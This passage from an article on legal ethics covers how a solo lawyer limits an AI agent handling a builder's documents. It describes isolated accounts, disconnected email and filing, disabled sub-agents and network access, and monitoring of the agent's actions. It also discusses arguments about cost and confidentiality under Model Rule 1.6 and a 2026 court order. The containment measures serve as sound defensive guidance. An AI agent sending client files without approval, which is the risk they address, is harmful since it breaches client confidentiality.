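She starts by setting up a separate login on her computer, with no other client's files and no saved passwords in it. She copies the builder's documents there and keeps the originals on a drive that she disconnects. She also uses a separate account with her AI vendor, so that saved memory from other matters can't affect this one. If she uses her AI tool in a browser, its code may never run on her computer. Anthropic, for example, runs code from its web chat in a temporary container that can't open the user's own files.

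Next, she leaves email, the calendar, cloud storage and the court's filing system disconnected, which removes the agent's usual ways of sending anything. Where the product allows it, she switches off sub-agents, web search and network access for code. If it has no setting for sub-agents, she can give the agent 100 documents at a time, so it has little need to delegate. Some products come with agents already on and need extra care. Clio, for example, turns on Clio Work's agent features for all users by default, though administrators can opt out of AI features.

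She should also keep her instructions narrow and, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* advises, avoid requests such as "Check my email and handle everything". Harvard University Information Technology's *AI Features* recommends checking an agent's progress during long tasks, reviewing its actions as well as its results, and stopping it if either goes wrong. She can take all of these precautions without security staff.

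Before sending anything to the supplier, she searches for the names of the owner's lawyers and reads every match. She has an advantage over a large firm here, because she probably knows the case well enough to recognise the pasted memo. But she can't easily check what the vendor's sandbox can contact, and she may have no complete log. If the documents include medical records or trade secrets, these gaps may be a good reason not to use the agent.

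### Whether expensive controls divide the profession

Leben, a former appellate judge who now teaches legal ethics, argues in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession* that the safest commercial product shouldn't become the minimum for every lawyer. Otherwise, the minimum would rise whenever a vendor released a more expensive version, and ethics rules could come to require security that only large firms can buy.

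Leben bases the argument on the factors for reasonable efforts in comment 18 to Model Rule 1.6, which concern the benefit and cost of each additional safeguard. A solo practitioner whose vendor already promises not to train on her data or keep it for long should ask how much protection an enterprise contract would add and whether that justifies the price. Leben notes that the ABA's 2024 opinion on generative AI omits cost from its list of these factors, and has found no formal ethics opinion that applies them to the choice between consumer and enterprise AI.

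In *Morgan v. V2X*, an employment case in Colorado, the defendant wanted to keep confidential information out of AI tools unless the vendor's contract ruled out training on it and allowed it to be deleted. The plaintiff, who was representing himself, objected that this would create a "technological gap", because the defendant's lawyers could still use their own systems. In March 2026 the magistrate judge granted much of the request, while acknowledging that the restriction would bar self-represented people from most mainstream consumer tools. The hotel owner's lawyer should check for such an order before uploading the builder's documents, because it would bind her even if the ethics rules allowed the upload.

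Many of the most useful limits on agents are cheap, which weakens the cost argument. Working on copies, leaving email disconnected and using a separate account take a solo practitioner some time and may require a second subscription. Harvey's connection to Intapp requires two licences, but it mainly solves a problem that a lawyer without colleagues doesn't have. She still has to keep her own clients' files apart, but she can do much of that with separate accounts.

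Leben describes a similarly modest routine for a lawyer who has to summarise thousands of pages of medical records. She uploads only the records she needs to a separate workspace, has the AI replace names with pseudonyms, moves only the summaries into her main workspace and deletes the temporary one. Leben thinks these layers of protection should count in her favour even if she doesn't have an enterprise subscription.

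Regulators could therefore require every lawyer to keep agents from sending client files without approval, and let each firm choose its product. A leak harms a solo practitioner's client just as much as a large firm's, so a small budget shouldn't excuse a firm from limits that cost almost nothing. But some lawyers would still have worse vendor contracts than others. An agent that can't send email still passes documents to its vendor, and a solo practitioner usually has to accept the vendor's terms.
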